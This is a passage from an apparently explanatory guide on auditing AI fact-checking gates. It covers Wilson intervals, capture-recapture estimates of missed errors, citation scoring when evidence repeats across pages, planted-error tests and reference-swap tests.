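Some verdicts will also vary from one run to the next. Full Fact's daily tests found a few clear inconsistencies, including one case where a model abandoned a coherent answer. Auditors should therefore run some questions more than once.

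### How certain the error rate is

Eight errors in 400 passed claims is 2%, but another sample from the same gate could easily contain 5 or 12. For an observed error rate $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$ claims, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

For 8 errors in 400, this gives a range of about 1% to 4%. If another gate had 14 errors in 400, the audit would not show which gate was better.

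Small groups need larger samples than random sampling would give them. One error in 40 claims is a rate of 2.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 13%. This calculation also assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from one answer often share a mistake. The simplest remedy is to sample one claim per answer.

The interval doesn't account for errors that the auditors overlooked. The mathematician George Pólya devised a way to estimate these, which Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, explains. Suppose there are $e$ errors, and two checkers find each one with probabilities $p$ and $q$. They find about $a = pe$ and $b = qe$ errors. If they work independently, about $c = pqe$ errors appear on both lists, so

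$$\frac{ab}{c} = \frac{pe \times qe}{pqe} = e$$

Suppose two checkers examine the same 1,500 passed claims. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 10 errors found by both. The first checker therefore found 10 of the second's 15 errors, or two thirds. If the first checker also found two thirds of all the errors, there are 30 in total.

The checkers found 25 different errors between them. The formula from Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the number that both missed:

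$$\frac{(a-c)(b-c)}{c} = \frac{10 \times 5}{10} = 5$$

Including these raises the estimated error rate from 1.7% to 2%. With so few errors, the estimate is rough, and a total of 25 or 36 would also be plausible.

The total will be too low if the checkers tend to find the same errors, perhaps because they search the same archive. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases are missing from medical records, and they face the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often responsible for reporting it to the other registers too. Testing for this dependence requires at least one more source.

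Some errors are also harder to spot than others. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that models that ignore this can be extremely misleading. If the 1,500 claims contained another 30 errors that neither checker could find, the two lists would not change and the estimate would still be 30, half the true total. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

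### When several passages are right

Developers also test whether a system cites the right evidence, often by approving one passage for each fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) shows how this can mark correct citations as wrong. One question asks for the highest recorded percentage of voters who thought an election had involved more mudslinging than earlier ones. The approved evidence, a chart on page 7 of a report, gives 92%. A chart and a sentence on page 34 give the same figure, but a system that cites page 34 gets no credit.

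The researchers found such copies outside the approved evidence for 19.5% of questions in one test and 28% in another. For 46 questions with a copy on a different page, a keyword search seemed to rank a correct page first only 19.6% of the time, but the figure rose to 43.5% when the researchers accepted every page that stated the fact. Across all the questions, including those without copies, accepting these pages raised the search methods' scores by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

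Accepting equivalent passages also changed which systems looked best at choosing citations. It reversed 11.4% of the pairwise rankings among 65 of the stronger systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, fell from 9th to 19th, while a specially trained version of Qwen2.5 rose from 20th to 4th. The original scoring gave higher scores to systems that cited every copy than to those that cited one sufficient passage.

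A gate tuned on the original scores could start blocking sound claims because their evidence was on page 34. The approved passages were wrong or incomplete for about 5% of questions.

Claude, an AI model, labelled the questions for the study. Two human reviewers rechecked 60 questions and confirmed most of its labels, but they found copies in 4 of the 30 questions that Claude had labelled as having none. The main figures therefore probably understate how common copies are.

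Pages 7 and 34 count as one evidence root because they belong to the same report, even when either page can support the claim.

### Planting known errors

A random audit of a good gate finds few errors to learn from. Testers can create more by altering claims they have already confirmed from primary records. Suppose they alter 200 claims, leave another 200 unchanged, and run them all through the gate. If it passes 30 of the altered claims and 170 of the unchanged ones, it passes 15% of false claims and 85% of true ones. If it passed the altered claims more often than the unchanged ones, it would be making answers less accurate. Testers need the unchanged claims to detect a gate that catches every planted error only because it stops everything.

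The planted errors should resemble real ones, and the EBU toolkit includes good examples. ChatGPT gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in the UK and Europe, but that was the figure for the UK alone. Perplexity said that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, although he was prime minister for four of them.

Someone other than the gate's developers should write the test errors. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a tool that detects when an AI rewrite turns hearsay into fact. The developers first tested it on examples they had written themselves, which overstated its performance four times before they stopped trusting them. On news articles that other people had labelled, the tool found only 49% of the wording that attributes a statement to someone.

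Testers can also plant errors in a private copy of the reference. They should never use a live page for this, since other people might repeat the error. If a draft contains the same error, a gate that needs only one source will probably pass it, but a corroboration gate should flag the error because no independent source supports it.

The drafts should also include true claims that the altered reference contradicts, to show how much damage the gate does when the model is right. Suppose a replacing gate overwrites 70% of these claims. If the ordinary reference is wrong about 4% of claims, and the model rarely shares the reference's errors, the gate would make about 2.8% of all claims false. A model that was wrong about only 2% of claims would be more accurate without this gate, even if the gate corrected all the model's mistakes.

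### Swapping the reference

In a swap test, testers run the same drafts through the gate twice, each time with a reference that has different evidence roots, and list the claims whose verdicts change. The earlier comparison of biographies against the web and Wikipedia showed how much the choice of reference can affect verdicts. A changed verdict doesn't show which reference is right, so auditors check those claims against primary records.

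This check can show that a reference does more harm than good on a particular subject. Suppose 100 claims about local history pass only with the gate's usual reference, and auditors find that 70 of them are false. The developer should replace that reference for local history, even if it works well elsewhere. Auditors should still check a random sample of the claims whose verdicts don't change, because both references may contain the same error.

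Testers should also try a reference on an unrelated subject. Nearly every "supported" verdict should then become "not settled". If many stay the same, the judge model is relying on its memory, and the gate may be adding delay without checking anything. A change to "contradicted" would also be wrong. In an example of this error from the EBU toolkit, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one.

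Testers who remove one passage instead of swapping the whole reference also need to remove any others that repeat the same fact. Yuan and colleagues took questions that four AI models had answered correctly from documents with repeated facts. When the researchers covered only the approved passage, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they covered every copy they had identified, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. With one passage covered, many answers had seemed independent of the document because the models could still read the same fact on another page.
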